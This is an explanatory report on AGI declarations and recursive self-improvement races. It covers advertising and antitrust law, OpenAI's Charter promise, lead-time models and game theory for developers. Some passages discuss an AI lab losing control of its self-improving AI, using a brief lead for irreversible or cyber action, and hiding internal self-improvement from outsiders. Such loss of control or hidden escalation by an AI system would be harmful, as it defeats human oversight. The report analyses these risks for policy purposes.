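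Fraud rules also apply to private companies. If OpenAI sold shares to a private investor based on an AGI claim its executives knew to be false, the investor could sue. In 2024, two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Those cases were simpler than a dispute over AGI would be, because the SEC could check the firms' claims without resolving a contested definition.

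### What OpenAI can tell customers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against advertising that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making it.

The nearest precedent is the FTC's 2024 case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A company that sells a model as AGI is making a similar comparison with people, but across many professions.

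It could defend itself by arguing that the phrase is only puffery, a vague boast that nobody relies on. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on its context. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's used it in advertisements that compared the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

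"Welcome to the AGI era" would probably count as puffery for the same reason, especially from someone who had just called AGI fuzzy and told listeners to judge for themselves. That might change if OpenAI put the phrase on a sales page above a claim that Astra could replace an accounts department. OpenAI would then need evidence that Astra could do so, and a customer who had dismissed staff because of the claim would have little trouble showing that it influenced their decision.

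A company advertising AGI could not rely on an unusual definition of its own unless it explained that definition clearly, because the FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement makes on a reasonable consumer. If Andrew Ng is right that the public takes AGI to mean a computer that can do most or all knowledge work, an advertiser that gave no other definition would have to support roughly that claim. OpenAI's terms of use have long warned customers not to treat its models' output as a substitute for professional advice. That warning would help OpenAI in a lawsuit over a particular mistake, but would be awkward to explain next to an advertisement for AGI.

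### The money that depends on belief

Microsoft's finances depend on OpenAI's success in ways that no AGI clause ever covered. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June, including the revenue share. This was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of that year.

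According to Foley, Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders at the end of 2025. OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion, which is more than seven times the reported cap on the revenue share. OpenAI can pay for those orders only if its own customers keep spending or investors keep lending and buying shares.

A credible AGI claim could help with both, by persuading a large company to move work to OpenAI's agents or a fund to buy shares at a higher price. But customers will also judge the claim by how the model performs in their offices. A company that bought a thousand subscriptions expecting AGI might cancel them at renewal if its staff still had to correct half the work. If many customers did the same, Microsoft could lose far more in unpaid cloud orders than it would have lost through a declaration under the old contract.

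## Would the first developer to reach recursive self-improvement leave its rivals behind?

The first developer whose AI research became self-sustaining would pull ahead in capability, but its lead in time would not necessarily grow. A rival that crossed the same threshold six months later, and then sped up just as much, would still be six months behind. The leader would make far more progress in those six months than it could have before, though, and might use them to do something its rivals could not undo.

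### Why a small lead might become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. They argue that once AI does all AI research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best available AI is at research. The leader has the best AI, so it improves fastest, and each improvement speeds up the next. They conclude that the gap can only grow, so even a small lead at the threshold becomes insurmountable.

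This argument leaves out chips and assumes that rivals learn nothing from the leader. It also depends on how we measure a lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's AI is today, from the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. When progress accelerates, the capability gap can become enormous while the calendar lag stays the same.

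### A rival six months behind

Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader's gains become self-sustaining. The leader then works four times as fast as before. The rival continues at the old speed, crosses the threshold six months later, and then works four times as fast too.

In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old speed, so the gap grows from six months of old-speed progress to 24. But the rival can now cover that gap in six months, so it still reaches every later level of capability six months after the leader.

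The table shows what happens under other assumptions, with the gap measured in months of progress at the old speed.

| | Gap when the rival crosses | Gap six months later | Calendar lead by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work four times as fast | 24 | 24 | 6 months |
| Each doubles its speed again six months after crossing | 24 | 48 | 6 months |
| Each returns to the old speed six months after crossing | 24 | 6 | 6 months |
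| The rival only doubles its speed | 24 | 36 | 9 months |
| The rival also learns from the leader's products | 12 | 7 | Under 2 months |

If the leader keeps speeding up and its rival follows the same path, the capability gap between them grows even though the lead in time stays the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stayed at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's speed.

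If the gains die out, the gap shrinks back to its original size. If the leader's progress then stopped altogether, the rival would catch up within six months.

The leader's calendar lead grows only if its rival gains less from self-improvement, perhaps because the rival has fewer chips. A rival that only doubles its speed falls another month behind every two months.

In the last case, the rival does its own research and also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by studying what the leader sells. It crosses the threshold after about three months instead of six, and the lead then dwindles. Gan's model uses almost the same rate of learning, but that rate comes from a scenario rather than data.

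Learning from the leader helps a rival get close but not overtake, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six.

A lead that stays constant in months can also become a larger lead in capability if progress is fastest at the end. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the leader gets halfway only after about 15. In Gan's model, a rival following the same path six months behind would be about 30% of the way along when the leader finished.

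### How long leads have lasted

The research group Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long as 100 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the top spot in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

Companies have stayed in the lead for longer than individual models, because a developer often replaces its own leading model. OpenAI, for example, led for more than six months, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. Epoch AI also counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Seven weeks is therefore an underestimate of how long a developer stays clearly ahead.

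The leading developers were close together in late 2026. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 points on Epoch AI's index, just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This probably put Anthropic two or three months ahead, since Epoch AI equates eight points with about four months in another comparison. The lead did not last that long. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on the index when Hong (2026) tested them for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

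An overall score can also hide who is ahead in the skills that matter for self-improvement. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics at release but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly developers outside the leading group catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out in November. It grew only because a month had passed, and the next strong release will shorten the lag for open-weight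 models again.

Other measures give longer lags:

- Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report a lag of six to seven months.
- *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

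The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can tune a model to a public test. If so, followers take longer to catch up than the three months Raschka gives.

Rivals can match a new method quickly even if its inventor does not publish it. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid the models' full reasoning and did not explain in detail how it had trained them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January, 130 days later by Raschka's count. Open models had taken longer to catch up with earlier OpenAI models. By SemiAnalysis's scoring, they did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release, but they matched GPT-4o in seven months.

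A six-month lead is therefore a reasonable starting point for the example, and perhaps a generous one among the top American developers. But DeepSeek could use OpenAI's reasoning models and see that the idea worked, whereas rivals would get no such hint from a developer that kept a new research method secret.

### Who has the chips

If rivals need similar numbers of chips to follow the same path, leading American companies are much better placed than Chinese ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, this sevenfold advantage would make American research about 2.7 times as fast as Chinese research. Chips in the United States can serve customers anywhere, so these shares are only a rough guide to who controls the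 computing power.

The split between countries doesn't show whether one American company could shut out the others. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so about half of all AI computing power is less than nine months old. A developer that could buy most of the new chips for a year would have far more computing power than anyone else, and self-improving AI might earn it the money to buy them.

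The first developer would have trouble finding enough sellers if it tried to buy up the computing power its rivals need. Google designs its own chips, and Broadcom, which produces them, doubled its shipments of that computing power in one quarter of 2026. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have no obvious reason to deny computing power to one to benefit the other.

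Computing power may matter even more for catching up than for staying ahead. Gan finds that if the leader stopped advancing, a follower would take 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

### The dispute over winner-takes-all

The best argument for a decisive lead is that a temporary gap could be enough. In the example, the leader's AI is up to two years ahead for six months, and in that time the leader needs to succeed only once at something irreversible. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A company could use the time to sign long contracts with chip suppliers and customers, turning a temporary advantage in speed into a lasting one. A closed developer can also train its models on feedback from its own users, which Interconnects' *My bets on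 open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes as a way for such companies to stay ahead of open models.

The best argument that the first developer would not leave its rivals behind is that even very fast improvement in its AI might not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even if an intelligence explosion is likely, it is unclear whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Rivals could slow the leader with cyberattacks, or deter it by threatening them, although better AI might also help the leader defend itself. An explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case it would not benefit from being first.

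Much of what the leading developer would want to do also takes time outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues mention scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation. If an AI designs a better drug, the drug still has to go through clinical trials, and a rival may catch up in the meantime.

The first developer's lead could also be limited to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without improving at broader, economically valuable work. A company might then be two years ahead of its rivals at training models but only slightly ahead at bookkeeping.

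Customers may not need the best model. Mozilla finds that closed models can handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that open models can do the same about four months later, but either kind can do shorter tasks. A rival can keep customers if its cheaper model already does their work well enough. The case against the first developer leaving its rivals behind is therefore stronger for ordinary markets than for cyberattack or weapons research, where a brief advantage might be enough to disable a rival.

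### Keeping quiet or announcing

A developer with a self-improving system has good reasons to keep it in-house. In the example, when the rival crossed the threshold, the leader would be ahead by 24 months of progress at the old speed, but by only 12 if the rival could learn from the leader's products. Serving customers also takes chips away from research. In Gan's scenario, a developer running at full speed uses half its computing power to improve its models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If it moved the customers' share to research, research would go about 38% faster.

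Secrecy would also give rivals less reason to hurry. Chan and colleagues warn that if one state seemed likely to gain a decisive lead, a rival state could threaten or take pre-emptive action.

But a company that sells nothing has to pay for its chips some other way, and a public claim can help raise the money. It might also persuade weaker competitors to give up, an effect economists have studied in models of research races. These benefits tempt companies to exaggerate. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks it is natural to be sceptical when companies that may soon sell shares at very high valuations describe how powerful their technology is. However, he doubts any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product could do.

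A developer's most likely choice is partial disclosure. It can announce that AI is speeding up its research and sell a good model, while keeping its best model and methods to itself. Anthropic already does much of this.

Such a policy could make public rankings very misleading. Suppose the leader releases each model six months after building it. When the rival crosses the threshold, the leader's newest product is also at the threshold, so the companies look level on every public index. Yet the leader's internal AI is ahead by what would have been 24 months of progress at the old speed. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

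The best evidence of a hidden feedback loop would come from inside the company. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, write that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. They say current reporting laws either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. They suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI makes, the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. If the share spent on running those systems rose quickly while efficiency growth also accelerated, that would be a strong sign of a feedback loop.

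Outsiders have weaker clues. A company might buy far more computing power than its customers seem to use, but it could be planning a large training run. A model might score well above the trend, as Fable 5.2 did, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that its score is one data point. Employees can also speak out. Conitzer cites a post by Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic, saying that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Such a statement shows what one insider believes the companies intend, but not how far their systems have advanced.

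### Conitzer's game

Whether a developer should start recursive self-improvement depends partly on what its rival will do. Conitzer models this as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each chooses once whether to start. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1, and its rival gains nothing from that start. Each start also does expected damage *r* to both players.

If the risks add up, two processes do damage of 2*r*. The table shows one player's payoff, and the other's is symmetrical.

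| | Rival starts | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Player waits | −*r* | 0 |

In both columns, starting changes the player's payoff by 1 − *r*, so it is the better choice whenever *r* is below 1, whatever the rival does. Conitzer works through three values:

- With *r* at 1/4, both players start and each gets 1/2, which is better than if neither had started.
- With *r* at 3/4, both still start, but each ends up with −1/2. They would both have been better off waiting. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.
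- With *r* at 3/2, starting does a player more harm than good even if the rival waits, so neither starts.

Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which the risk is entirely shared because recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger, and both players get 1 − *r* if both start. With *r* at 3/2, a player whose rival waits should also wait, because starting would lower the payoff from 0 to −1/2. But if the rival starts, the player should start too, because the player faces the damage either way and gaining the benefit raises the payoff from −3/2 to −1/2.

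Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which both developers wait and one in which both start. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a duplex that may be built of extremely flammable materials. If either lights candles, the whole house could burn down, so a tenant who expects the neighbour to light candles gains nothing by not doing so. It would be odd for two sensible tenants to both light candles, but they might do so out of habit if small candles had always been safe and only large ones were now on sale. AI developers could make the same mistake because they are used to pushing ahead with less dangerous systems.

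In this version, waiting is rational if the player trusts its rival enough, and the greater the danger, the less trust it needs. With *r* at 3/2, a player should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will start is below one in three. With *r* at 3, the threshold is two in three.

Conitzer thinks the right model is probably between the two extremes. The table adds a middle case, in which a second process does half as much extra damage as the first.

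| | Risks add up | Second process adds half | Risk fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start, and both gain | *r* below 0.5 | *r* below 0.67 | *r* below 1 |
| Both start, and both lose | *r* from 0.5 to 1 | *r* from 0.67 to 1 | Never |
| Each should do what the other does | Never | *r* from 1 to 2 | *r* above 1 |
| Both wait | *r* above 1 | *r* above 2 | Never |

The common argument that "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to start recursive self-improvement only if the rival's process would cause most of the damage by itself. If a second process adds its own danger, starting one makes things worse for everyone, including the developer who starts it.

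The game leaves out the main reason developers give for racing, the fear of losing. In Conitzer's payoffs, a player that waits while its rival starts suffers the damage but loses nothing more for being behind. Suppose that falling behind lowers a player's payoff by 1 and that being the only one to start raises it by 1. With *r* at 3/2 and risks that add up, a player whose rival waits now gets 1/2 by starting and 0 by waiting. If the rival starts, the player gets −2 by starting and −5/2 by waiting. Both therefore start and end up with −2 each, although without these two changes both would have waited. A belief that the winner takes all can make a ruinous race rational for each player, even if the belief is false.

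The assumptions that players are equal and choose only once also matter, because real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, so two firms in the same position might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other.

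Under restraint in their model, a firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Restraint is easier to sustain if safety research is faster or firms care more about future profits. A leader would have less to fear from giving up its lead if it could rely on its rival to slow down after drawing level, though competition law limits what the two could agree to.

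Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a longer delay before deployment makes it more tempting to stop cooperating, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

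## What would a declaration require or allow rival firms to do?

No publicly known law or contract requires a company's rivals to do anything when it declares AGI. The closest thing to such a requirement is OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with another developer and start helping it if that developer is about to reach AGI first. Each rival may respond as it likes, but competition law limits what rivals can agree to do together.

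### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that a late race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. The two sides would agree on the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

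OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". The two-year trigger is only an example, so the promise could apply at a 40% chance of success or not apply at 60%. It is also unclear how much OpenAI would have to give up. It might stop training new models but keep selling ChatGPT, or it might lend the other project its chips and researchers.

An AGI claim might release OpenAI from this promise because of the words "before we do", although it no longer releases the company from its payments to Microsoft. If Greg Brockman was right in September 2026 that OpenAI had already reached AGI, no rival could get there first and the promise could never apply.

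OpenAI did not specify in the Charter who makes this decision, so its own directors would make it first. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. The other nine would decide whether a business they also direct should leave its main market.

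Those directors may not be free to put investors first. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only its mission on safety and security issues. If a decision to stop competing counts as a safety issue, they would have to disregard shareholders' losses. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release, but the memorandum does not mention a power to make the company help a competitor.

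### Could anyone enforce the promise?

The promise gained some legal weight when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI agreed with California that the new company would publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a slightly stronger commitment to use those principles as well as publish them.

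The California memorandum sends disputes to a court in San Francisco, but it covers only OpenAI and the attorney general, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help could not sue under it. The attorney general could sue, but would have to ask a judge to enforce a promise whose details OpenAI had left to future negotiations. Courts rarely order one company to work with another on terms that neither has agreed to. A judge might more plausibly order OpenAI's directors to consider the promise properly and explain their decision.

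Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), published by a coalition critical of OpenAI's plans, concludes that the promise survived the restructuring but does not legally bind the company because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. The coalition still considered the promise important, and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

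OpenAI may also be able to rewrite the Charter. It has to give California 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as adopting a new mission or moving out of the state, but changes to the Charter are not on the list. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address, so OpenAI and the state could disagree about whether OpenAI is committed to the 2025 text or to whatever it later publishes at that address.

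### What "Our principles" changed

The five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and they do not include the promise to stop and assist. Altman set them out on April 26, 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft announced their latest amendment.

The passage closest to the Charter's commitment predicts that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is an expectation rather than a commitment. It also depends on an unsolved safety problem, not on a rival's lead, and OpenAI could collaborate while still competing.

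Altman did not mention the Charter or say that the promise had ended, although he wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about changes to its operating principles. In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as the ones that guide its work, but the Charter was still on its website in August, including the promise. The promise therefore seems to remain formally in force, although OpenAI has stopped presenting it as part of its plans.

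### A rival that reports recursive self-improvement

Suppose a rival shows, and outside checks confirm, that its AI research has become self-sustaining. Like the specialist described earlier, its system is superb at AI research but still lacks five of the abilities AGI requires.

That system is not AGI under the Charter's definition, but the promise depends on what the rival is likely to build next. At the specialist's odds, its chance of acquiring all five abilities within a year is 59%, already better than even. Over two years, the chance of acquiring each ability rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of acquiring all five rises to about 95%. Recursive self-improvement could therefore trigger OpenAI's promise even though it would have been poor grounds for a declaration under the Microsoft contract.

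OpenAI could still object, with good reason, that a rival that went ahead with full recursive self-improvement was not safety-conscious, since OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that nobody at the company knew how to reach it safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Amodei (2026), discusses a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer that kept to such a limit would be a better candidate for OpenAI's help, but it could not report that it had reached full recursive self-improvement.

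OpenAI would also have practical reasons to resist. It has promised Microsoft and Amazon hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, and it needs revenue from its products to pay them. If it were only six months behind the rival, its directors could tell themselves that OpenAI was close to AGI too.

### Microsoft as a competitor

The October 2025 agreement left Microsoft free to pursue AGI, so it could start competing without a declaration. The following month, Mustafa Suleyman announced a Microsoft "superintelligence" team. Its stated aim is to build AI that far exceeds people in fields such as medicine but stays under human control. In 2026 Microsoft released more models of its own, including some for transcribing speech and generating images.

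Even with these models, Microsoft trails OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It relies on other developers' models for many of its products, and its licence lets it keep using OpenAI's models through 2032, even if OpenAI declares them AGI.

Microsoft's investments give it a much larger interest in OpenAI's success than in Anthropic's. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Azure. If Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI and 2% of Anthropic, and a declaration by Anthropic moved $100 billion of market value from OpenAI to Anthropic, Microsoft would lose $27 billion on its OpenAI stake and gain $2 billion on its Anthropic stake. Extra cloud orders from Anthropic might make up part of the difference.

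A slowdown would give Suleyman's team at Microsoft time to catch up, but it could also reduce demand for the computing power that Microsoft sells to both companies. Nadella publicly backed a slower pace in September 2026, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*.

Other cloud companies had more to gain from a declaration when Azure still had exclusivity, which ended in April 2026. That change allowed OpenAI to sell through other clouds but did not entitle them to its models. Amazon can profit whether customers choose OpenAI or Anthropic, while Google would be helping a direct competitor of Gemini if it sold OpenAI's models.

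### How regulators assessed the partnership

In March 2025, after more than a year of consideration, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained actual control, which would have given the CMA a new reason to intervene. The CMA added that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

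In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch clouds, limit other companies' access to chips and staff, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The report described the market and did not decide whether any of the deals was legal.

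Neither authority based a public conclusion on the AGI clause, though it could have supported either side in a dispute about control. Microsoft could have argued that it did not control a company whose board could withhold its best technology. A critic could have replied that, until the board declared AGI, Microsoft had exclusive rights to nearly everything OpenAI made. The FTC staff's concern about sensitive information has become more pressing, since Microsoft may still have access to the research methods of a company it now openly competes with.

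In a *Class Action Complaint (2025)*, ChatGPT subscribers accused Microsoft of using an early agreement with OpenAI to restrain a direct competitor. They alleged that during a price war in February 2025, this restraint had inflated ChatGPT's prices per token (the unit of text that models process) to 100 to 200 times those of competitors. The partnership has since loosened, so even if the allegations are true, they describe the present market poorly.

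### Why a joint slowdown is legally risky

US antitrust law treats a company's own decisions differently from its agreements with competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors merely to fix prices or limit output without considering any benefits. They judge most other kinds of cooperation by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

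If AI developers agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous, their defence would closely resemble one that the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). In that case, an association had barred its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

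The government has objected to joint delay before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. AI developers' motives would look much better, because they would be delaying to reduce a danger, whereas the carmakers' delay made cars dirtier. But the effect on competition in research could be similar.

The table gives the likely treatment of several responses to a rival's declaration.

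| What the companies do | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One slows down by its own decision | Very low |
| Several ask Congress for a speed limit | Low, because the law protects joint lobbying |
| They share details of a dangerous failure | Usually low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| They adopt the same safety tests, and each decides when to release | Moderate, depending on how the tests affect competitors |
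| They agree to delay training or releases | High |
| OpenAI agrees with a rival to stop competing and assist it | High, and regulators might treat it as a merger |

The last row complicates the Charter's promise. OpenAI could lawfully choose on its own to stop competing, but the promise also involves an agreement with the rival it would be helping. Its directors might want to keep the promise, but their lawyers might tell them that they couldn't without the government's approval.

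### Amodei's request and the lawsuit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between laboratories, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

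The two positions are closer than they seem. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Companies can do much of that under existing law. On November 30, Altman and Brockman went further and called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A private agreement of that kind would carry much more risk than a shared test.

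Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. The plaintiffs want to represent all US subscribers. They say the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day of publication. They also say slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

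The subscribers must show that the companies had an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, even at the start of a case. Four executives publicly endorsing the same idea on one day is stronger evidence, but it does not establish who promised to delay what. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, which helps the companies' defence. The suit could still discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a company that loses an antitrust case can owe customers three times their losses.

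### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Conitzer's game shows why an antitrust exemption might be useful. When the risks add up, both developers may start self-improvement even though both would do better if they could agree to wait. Neither can safely wait without some assurance that the other will too, and giving the most direct form of that assurance is risky under antitrust law.

Companies near the threshold would also have little time to wait for legal guidance. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its review can take months. If research were moving at four times its old speed, a six-month review would take as long as the research that once took two years. A waiver granted beforehand would let companies talk to each other as soon as one of them saw signs of a self-sustaining loop.

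Opponents reply that the companies asking for the exemption stand to gain from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Leading companies that agreed to slow down together could protect their positions against newcomers and spend less on competing with each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that Trump administration officials used that term for the request. It describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than Amodei's request for a waiver for conversations.

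Some senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption to annual defence legislation, according to a September report (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Antitrust specialists seem less keen. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) asked a group of them whether an agreement to slow down for safety reasons should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own contributors, so this was not a survey of the profession, though one might have expected such a panel to be more sympathetic to companies that want relief from antitrust law.

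The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that they were still working on a replacement in July. But the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, who have a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the rules.

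The case for a waiver is therefore weakest for the safety conversations Amodei described, because the companies could probably hold most of them already if they left out commercial plans. The case is stronger for a joint limit on self-improvement, which existing law might well forbid. But a limit that important would work better as a statute, because each company would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its competitors, and the limit would also cover American developers that had refused to sign. Neither a statute nor a waiver would bind Chinese developers, and in December Moonshot's best open model was only about three months behind the leading public models.

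## What test and what judge could make a declaration reliable?

A law that limits self-improvement needs a test for whether self-improvement has begun, just as the old AGI clause needed a test for AGI. No known test for either is at once accurate, quick and hard to manipulate. Companies can mostly avoid the problem by writing dates and payment caps into their contracts. Governments that want to limit a dangerous technology can't avoid it, so they need a judge with access to the laboratories and a test with agreed tasks and error rates.

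### Six ways to fix the moment

| What settles it | Can outsiders observe it? | Can a party game it? | Does it come in time? | Can anyone dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's board decides | The vote, but not the evidence | Yes, by voting early or not at all | Whenever the board likes | Mainly by alleging bad faith |
| The partner must consent | Only the answer | Yes, by refusing | Perhaps never | Mainly by alleging bad faith |
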